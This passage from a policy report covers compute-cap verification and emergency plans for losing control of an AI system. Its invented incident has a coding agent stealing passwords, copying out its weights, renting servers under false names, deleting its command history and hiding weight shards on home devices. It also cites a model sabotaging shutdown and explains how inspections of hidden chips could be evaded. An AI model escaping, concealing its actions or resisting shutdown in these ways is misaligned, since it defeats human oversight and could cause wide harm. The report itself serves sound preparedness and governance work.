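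The claim that tracking may be infeasible now looks weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill's success, he admitted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not publicly confirm his account. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. The industry's ability to build tracking that resists smugglers can still fairly be called untested.

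The worry about foreign customers also has some basis. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, noted that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia that year over its H20 chips. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. A ping system needs neither, but it would make the chips trackable, and foreign buyers have no easy way to check that the chips can't also be shut down remotely. Publishing the firmware for outsiders to inspect would help, as would having an independent body run the servers.

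The Chip Security Act is now much closer to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo reports in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) that the text includes the Act and would require AI chips sent to data centres abroad to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) also describes new duties for businesses to track their chips. The defence bill would also require licences for remote access to advanced chips, which would cover the rented chips that location checks miss.

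As of 9 December neither house had voted on the negotiated bill, which also needed the president's signature. The negotiators may have changed the committee's deadline and its list of options. If they kept the one-year deadline and the bill became law that month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Under the committee's wording, the requirement would apply to a chip already abroad by then only if someone re-exported it or transferred it within the foreign country.

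## Design studies on verifying and enforcing an international limit on compute

The Chip Security Act would help one government track its own exports. An international cap on AI training would be harder to police, because each country would want proof that the others were complying, even at sites its inspectors could not enter without permission. No such agreement exists, but several groups have designed one or studied how inspectors could check compliance.

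*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they think the halt they propose might have to last for decades.

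### The draft agreement and its numbers

The draft creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. It sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP must report it, show officials the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

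These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Other proposals would allow much more compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several, including one ban that starts at 10^25 FLOP and two that start at 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another that starts at 2.5 × 10^25.

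The MIRI draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

Whether 16 is the right number depends on how long a group of that size needs for a forbidden run:

time = C / (N × r)

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. If r is 4 × 10^14 (about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision), sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs without permission but would need years to break the main ban.

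Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, and get 7.3 days and two years. Inspectors should probably use these figures, since a cheater would choose the fastest method. At that speed, a cluster of the permitted size, 16 chips, could also exceed the limit on further training of existing models in 73 days.

The same formula gives the size of the cluster that inspectors have to find. A cheater who wants to reach 10^24 FLOP in three months needs about 320 chips at the slower speed, or 130 at the faster one. The cheater could split the 320 chips among 20 sites of 16 each. The draft counts the sites as one cluster if they work together over a network, but each would look legal to a visitor. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the cheater would need about 320,000 chips at the slower speed, and inspectors could ignore small sites.

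### Looking for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap gets lower, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The table combines their account of how sites look with training times at the slower speed.

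| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A power supply of about 130 megawatts (MW) | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
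| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

**Satellite images** can reveal large sites without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site they can reveal is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from one program by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Estimates of a site's size from images are also rough. Epoch AI estimates power use partly by counting cooling fans, and the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

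A site just too small to recognise in satellite images would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP but not one of 10^24. Higher caps are easier to check but allow more powerful models, and any cap would have to come down as algorithms improved.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. A government could put chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding chips underwater would be much harder than the alternatives, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance and few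 companies can make the pressure vessels or lay the power cables.

**Electricity records** can reveal a building that uses a lot of power day and night, but many legitimate businesses also fit that pattern. There are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A hidden site using 0.1 MW, enough for 100 chips, would be one of millions of commercial customers. Grid records also miss sites that generate their own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

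**A chip registry** would require each country to declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records. This would catch owners who bought chips openly but didn't declare them. It would miss chips that passed through smugglers or several resellers, such as the hundreds of thousands that probably reached China illegally. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. If one government held all of the untraced chips and each was as powerful as an H100, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month.

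A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. In the same data, Epoch AI had located the data centres that held 15 per cent of the chips. By 3 December 2026, it estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI is a small research group that concentrated on large sites and used public sources, so governments should be able to find considerably more.

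**Whistleblowers** can reveal any kind of cheating, including sites that look ordinary from outside. The draft agreement would offer them asylum and forbid retaliation. Their value depends on how many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of talking within a year, the chance that at least one did would be 94 per cent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but smaller teams are less likely to include a whistleblower, and inspectors will have fewer potential whistleblowers to rely on as AI takes over more of the engineering.

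### How long a secret site could last

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be to be detectable, but not how long detection would take. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for the field, lists the risk of secret AI projects as an open question.

A timetable in the MIRI draft comes closest to an estimate. Scher and colleagues expect countries to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100, and 16 in the second year. The timetable assumes that national authorities help with the search and have begun tracking chips before the agreement takes effect. A government that was hiding the site would not cooperate like this. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips.

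Inspectors would need to be quick as well as thorough. Under the draft, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform more than 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due.

### Watching known data centres

Even if every data centre is on the list, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance by itself. Three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage), and the other three are technical.

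Security features in the chips could produce signed records of each job. These records would give the most detailed view, but an owner with physical access could exploit weaknesses in the security features, which is a serious problem when the owner is a state.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the owner said the chips were doing, which can reveal an undeclared training run in a declared building. Taps can't reach all the data passing between chips without a redesign of the hardware that connects them, and they are useless on encrypted data unless the owner shares the key.

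Sensors that measure power or heat are easier to add to existing equipment. They can show that chips are working harder than the declared jobs require. To check the declarations themselves, inspectors would rerun random parts of each job on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. The sensors are imprecise, however. If they accounted for 95 per cent of the work done in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5 per cent would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days.

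Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so their scheme suits a cap of roughly 10^25 FLOP or higher. MIRI's limits are 10 to 1,000 times lower and would probably be hard to enforce this way.

Inspectors who visit in person can count chips, look for tampering and check whether a suspicious building is what its owner claims, but they can still miss hidden chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the operator of a declared data centre might hide extra chips among the legitimate ones, keep them in a secret room, or move them during the inspection to areas that the inspectors have already checked.

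For undeclared sites, the MIRI draft allows up to 20 short-notice "challenge inspections" per country each year, with access within 24 hours. That is enough to follow up good tips but far too few to find sites without them. A worse problem is that each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

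### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear arms control shows that states will accept intrusive monitoring and disclosure. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect from abroad. A first AI agreement might similarly set its cap at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP so that inspectors could detect violations.

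The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several ways. The same AI chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, so counting chips is much weaker evidence of compliance than weighing uranium. Inspectors have to know what the chip is computing, which is often the owner's most valuable secret. Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to improve their methods, yet they have still often relied on national intelligence agencies to tell them about violations.

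The two regimes also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, yet the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as bad as a large nuclear war, so a compute limit with a similar record would count as a failure.

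Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show an arrangement is possible but don't show that it would work for AI. Their confidence that the agreement would be technically sufficient is also untested. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the proposed regimes for monitoring known chips and tracking new ones are sufficient, and they leave out how the United States and China would check each other. A design study can reveal a missing step or an impossible number, but without a trial it cannot measure how often inspectors would miss a determined cheater, how many false alarms they would raise, or whether companies would put up with them.

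Small parts of such a trial already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues recommend running more pilots and paying teams to try to defeat the equipment. Two friendly governments could go further without a treaty. One could hide 1,000 chips on its territory, and the other could try to find them. The time the search took would be the first measurement of how long a hidden site stays undetected.

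### Sanctions, sabotage and threats

The draft agreement's first response to cheating is more monitoring, followed by trade restrictions and other sanctions. Sanctions have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from most of them, but, as Scher and colleagues concede, North Korea kept its weapons despite them. Sanctions also work slowly, and a country with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

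As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country could act alone on credible evidence but would have to explain itself publicly, and the others would promise not to retaliate. This is probably the only enforcement that would apply to the United States or China, because either could veto a Council decision against itself. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the software that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states will attack a rival's programme, but they are weaker evidence that an attack ends one, since Iran still had nuclear facilities fifteen years after Stuxnet.

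In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on the threat of sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference and escalating if necessary to attacks on data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. They argue that the great powers are already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on how escalation would work and building data centres far from cities.

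Critics doubt that the threat would be credible or safe. Jason Ross Arnold argued in the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's progress reliably enough, so a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) also questioned the nuclear analogy. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a rival that may have nuclear weapons.

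A treaty cap would remove some of that uncertainty, because "more than 10^24 FLOP" is a clearer line than "a bid for dominance". It would also make sabotage easier, since the draft requires chips to be gathered in known places. Scher and colleagues count that as an advantage, because a country that knows others can disable its chips has less reason to cheat. They also mention a less violent option, in which each side installs kill switches in the other's data centres. Both governments would have to trust that nobody else could trigger the switches.

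### Proposals from late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on the models themselves, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

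perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word (strictly, a word or part of one) before seeing it, and n is the number of words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

A limit on perplexity would not loosen as algorithms improved, because perplexity measures the finished model's performance rather than the computing power used to train it. Inspectors could test any model they had access to, but they would still have to find hidden models by finding the chips. This kind of limit would therefore add to the work of verification without removing any of it.

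Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make a model much better at a job without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

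The British government's plan is broader and less specific. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The listed topics are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and do not include a cap on compute. The staged plan that accompanies the MIRI draft starts with joint declarations and limited disclosures. Negotiations on a training cap come only in the third stage, after governments have begun to exchange information about their data centres.

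## Expert plans for losing control of an AI system

If limits on computing power fail, somebody may build an AI system that no longer obeys its operators. Several research groups published plans for that kind of emergency between July 2025 and June 2026. The plans concentrate on different stages, so following one incident from start to finish is the easiest way to see what a complete plan would contain.

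### One incident from alarm to repair

Gruetzemacher borrows a sequence of steps from computer security: people detect a problem, verify it, contain it, neutralise the threat and recover. Somani and colleagues focus more on escalation, in which the people who found the problem hand it to someone with the power to act.

In this example, the same invented model, which needs twelve hours to get beyond reach, works as a coding agent at an AI company. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitoring program flags a warning sign: the agent has opened an account with a cloud company. By then it has stolen some passwords and copied out its weights, and it is starting to rent servers under false names. By 9 a.m. it will have spread to more machines than anyone can find.

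The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that the model learned by mistake in training, and gradual drift in behaviour after release. Opening the account counts as unauthorised acquisition only if somebody has written down what the agent may do. Apollo Research recommends giving each system only the permissions its task requires. This is mainly a way to prevent harm, but it also makes alarms more informative, because there is rarely an innocent explanation for an agent exceeding clear limits. At this stage only the company can act, because nobody else sees its logs.

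The engineer on duty and a security analyst then have to confirm that the alarm is real. An employee might have given the agent a password to save time, or a human hacker might be using the agent. To rule these out, they need logs that the agent cannot edit and a record of how it normally behaves. By 4 a.m. they know that the agent deleted part of its command history and that copies of the agent are starting up at two cloud companies.

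IST offers a scale for judging how serious such signs are, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has failed and harm is widespread). The invented incident fits three levels. It is Level 2 as an isolated incident outside the laboratory, Level 3 because one system shows at least two of the seven behaviours, and Level 4 because the system shows three of them and has concealed its actions. The levels overlap because some criteria describe a single incident and others describe the state of AI in general. IST also reports that all seven behaviours have already appeared in deployed systems. By its own criteria, the world is therefore at Level 2 or higher, although IST declines to say which level currently applies. A playbook would need a simpler rule, such as using the highest level that any criterion supports.

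Escalation begins when an engineer phones whoever can take the model offline. The company has to name that person and a deputy in advance, and write down the threshold for making the call. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The company also has to tell the government, but the usual deadlines are too long for this case. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give companies at most 24 hours to notify an agency, which could then coordinate emergency containment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing rules. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires one within 72 hours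 of a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the company used the full 24 hours, starting at 4 a.m., officials would hear about the incident 19 hours after the model had got beyond reach. The Future Society's *AI security policy* states that "reporting is not response". A government phone line staffed at night would help more than a slightly shorter deadline.

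At 5 a.m. the company's designated officer orders containment. Engineers cancel the stolen passwords and stop every copy of the agent in the company's own data centre, while the two cloud companies freeze the rented accounts. The cloud companies need to agree in advance whose requests they will accept, or they will lose time checking that the caller is genuine. The kill switch also has to work even if the model interferes with it. IST describes experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in later tests, but some models still interfered with the shutdown.

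Operators don't always have to shut everything down at once. In 2023 Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out a range of "deployment corrections", from restricting particular users or uses of a model to withdrawing it entirely. Their proposal covered only models whose developers control access, which leaves out open-weight models. Gruetzemacher's graduated measures go much further:

- **Class 0** measures affect at most a single facility. They include closer monitoring, isolating the system and switching it off.
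- **Class 1** measures interrupt networks, groups of data centres or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could itself be catastrophic.

Gruetzemacher expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. The invented incident is one of the rare cases in between. By 7 a.m., two hours before the deadline, the cloud companies have frozen the accounts. Containment would have come too late if the designated officer had slept through three hours of phone calls.

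Neutralisation means finding and removing whatever is left before anyone lifts the restrictions. Gruetzemacher describes how a model might prepare for this by splitting its weights among many people's home devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the model when restrictions seem to be easing. The company, the cloud companies and government security staff would therefore have to search far beyond the rented servers. A list of digital fingerprints of the weights, made in advance, would help them recognise copies, unless the model had encrypted those copies.

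Another idea, from Michael Vermeer of RAND, is to build an AI system that hunts the rogue one. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which would give people a second system to worry about. The surest methods are to replace the affected equipment or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely.

Recovery is fairly simple in this case. The company restarts its systems in a limited "safe mode", checks them and finds out how the agent got the passwords. After a Class 2 shutdown, governments would have to restore power and supplies of food and medicine, so they would need reserves and a plan for using them. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed and whether it leaves people free to change course.

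### What the plans are based on

| Plan | Basis | Main subject | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues, July 2025 | Gaps in current arrangements | Detection, escalation and containment | Governments together with AI companies |
| Apollo Research, November 2025 | 130 works on AI risk and related subjects | Limits on where AI systems work and what they may do | Policymakers and the organisations that use AI |
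| Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026 | Warning methods from intelligence agencies | Warning signs | AI companies and policymakers, using one scale |
| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | Analogies with nuclear strategy, stock markets and power grids | Containment, neutralisation and recovery | Operators at first, then national authorities |
| Zhang and colleagues, June 2026 | Comparison of Chinese, European and American rules | Tests and safeguards before an emergency | Chinese regulators |

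The document Apollo Research calls a playbook recommends having emergency response plans but doesn't contain one, and it lists which safeguards are effective as an open question. Its main contribution is the scale that runs from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, an American government threshold for a national-level cyberattack, adjusted for inflation.

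The estimates for the 12 scenarios run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none is small enough to count as a deviation, although most real incidents probably would be. The researchers also used the same dollar figure to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt. This puts every scenario on one diagonal line, so the chart cannot show disasters that are severe but easy to interrupt, or mild but very hard to interrupt. Those would need quite different plans, and Apollo Research suggests them as a subject for future work.

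Gruetzemacher first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Response plans can't help in the impossible cases, so people have to prevent the loss of control. For example, robots could stop working unless humans regularly renewed a cryptographic permission, and power stations could have physical off-switches that no software can bypass. The costly cases are either accidents, which suit automatic circuit breakers, or cases where the system resists, which require people to escalate their response one step at a time.

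To use this scheme, the people on duty at 4 a.m. have to know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and acknowledges that this is a serious limitation. It also affects the rule for choosing a measure, which is roughly that the incident should threaten at least as much damage as the measure would cause. That rule doesn't include the chance of a false alarm. A fuller version would be to act when

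p × s × D > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, s is the probability that the measure works, D is the damage it would prevent and C is the damage it would cause. Suppose that cutting off a region's networks would cause $10 billion of damage and, if the alarm were real, would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. It would be worth doing only if the alarm had more than a 20 per cent chance of being real. Two hours of checking might raise that probability from 10 per cent to 60, so the quality of verification can decide whether a drastic measure is justified.

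The five plans agree on quite a lot. They recommend earlier detection, clear responsibility for decisions, and arrangements between companies and governments made before an emergency. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already studied how the American government could prepare, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. The agreement among the five plans is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Apollo Research cites RAND, IST cites both of them, and Gruetzemacher builds on both.

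Asking experts more systematically would help only to a limited extent, because they too have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 24 American experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others think. This can identify the measures that experts consider most promising.

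### Prevention or response, national or international

Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention, and compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. China already has an emergency system called "One Plan, Three Systems", which combines an emergency plan with systems of institutions, procedures and laws. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

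The proposal from Zhang and colleagues mainly fits the first two phases. Regulators would require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what safeguards each result would trigger. For the later phases, official Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 define four severity levels and set out response procedures for companies that offer generative AI. But existing Chinese rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems, so it is unclear how well these procedures would work against a model trying to escape.

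Apollo Research argues against relying on prevention because, once capable systems have enough access to do great harm, each change in how people use them brings another chance of losing control. Unless that risk is zero, it argues, a loss of control will eventually happen. If each of 100 changes carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 63 per cent. But this reasoning holds only if the risk doesn't fall quickly. If it started at 1 per cent and halved with each change, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent for any number of changes. Prevention could be enough if safety improved that fast, but nobody has shown that it will. Preparing a response plan as well takes comparatively little effort, and players in a RAND exercise wanted a detailed one before the crisis began (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

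Experts agree less about who should lead when an incident crosses borders. Zhang and colleagues give the main role to national regulators. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, wants international organisations to have protocols ready to use without waiting for states to agree. For financial shocks caused by AI, it suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries.

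Gruetzemacher thinks that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty, but doesn't develop the point. In the invented case, one of the cloud companies might be abroad. A national plan would work only if that company or its government responded, while an international body could pass on the request but probably couldn't enforce it. A prior agreement between the two governments would be more useful than a national plan or an international body, and they could make one without waiting for a worldwide system.

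### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have their own plans, known as frontier safety policies or frameworks. Each describes dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take if a model develops them. METR, the research group that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

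Some AI companies' safety plans have included promises to stop work. OpenAI's 2025 framework committed it to halting development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the framework let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but a February 2026 revision made that promise conditional. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described a wider retreat. A promise to halt that depends on what rivals do is likely to fail when it is most needed, because a company is most tempted to break it when a rival is close behind.

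The frameworks also give authority to people or committees who may not be available at 5 a.m. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, governance bodies such as its safety council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Such review is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but too slow for an escape in progress unless someone can act first and get approval later. Someone also has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. According to an August 2026 report, OpenAI had disbanded the team that did this. If so, OpenAI's ability to apply its thresholds depends heavily on who took over that work.

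Outside reviewers have criticized AI companies' plans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and concluded that the safety frameworks "have weak teeth". An earlier part of the same project, *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), found no public plan for controlling misbehaving models at several companies. One company replied that it had emergency measures but had not published a plan.

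These grades partly measure openness. Seven reviewers worked largely from public documents, and only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, so a company with a good secret plan would have scored badly. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies have also been preparing for the "day after" a disaster. Companies may be justified in keeping such plans secret, since publishing emergency measures would help a model evade them, but they could let a regulator inspect the plans privately.

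### How to score a plan

The numbers in these plans mostly classify incidents, as Apollo Research's $1.4 billion figure and IST's count of warning signs do. They much less often set targets for the people responding. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that companies' frameworks also often don't explain why they set a threshold where they did or how test results translate into levels of risk. Without those explanations, an outsider can check whether a company followed its plan but not whether the plan was good.

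An assessor could start by measuring how many of the known types of oversight failure a plan covers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to generate about 250 ways oversight of an AI system could fail, then grouped them into about 30 types. In one, the overseers see exactly what the system is doing but have too narrow an idea of what counts as a threat. In another, a long run of good performance leads them to stop checking. If a plan names a warning sign, a responsible person and an action for each of 24 of the 30 types, its coverage is 80 per cent. The list comes from an analysis of one fairly simple system, so it would need additions for a model that had already escaped.

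Coverage shows only what is on paper. Each stage of the playbook also suggests something to measure in practice:

| Stage | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Warning sign | Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors flag, and false alarms per week |
| Confirmation | Time staff take to tell a planted incident from an innocent one, and how often they are right |
| Escalation | Time until someone with authority answers, including at night |
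| Containment | Time to stop every known copy of a harmless test model |
| Neutralisation | Share of hidden test copies that searchers find |
| Recovery | Time to restore essential services from clean backups |

It would be better to report the weakest stage and the total time from alarm to containment than to average the results, because an average can hide a critical failure. A company with perfect scores at five of the six stages but nobody authorised to order containment would average 83 per cent, yet could not contain the system. In the invented case, the time from alarm to containment was five hours, and anything over seven would have failed.

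Reliability is harder to establish than speed. To be 95 per cent confident that a plan works at least nine times in ten, a company would need 29 successful drills in a row. At one full drill a year, starting in 2026, that would take until the 2050s. Single steps are much easier to test. The company could phone its designated officer at a random hour every week and have 29 results in under seven months, though these calls would not reveal mistakes people make when handing an incident over to someone else.

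## Legal analysis of who could order an AI system shut down

In the invented incident, the AI company ordered the shutdown itself. If it had refused, or if its designated officer had missed the phone calls, someone else would have needed the legal power to give the order. Legal analysis can establish who has that power and when they may use it, but not whether the shutdown would succeed.

The clearest example so far came in June 2026, when the US government used export law against two of Anthropic's models. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a power designed for the purpose.

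### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards, had been released to the public only a few days earlier. Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The ban applied "until further notice". It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

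The order left Americans free to use the models. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours the company withdrew both models from everyone. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the department allowed 90 minutes.

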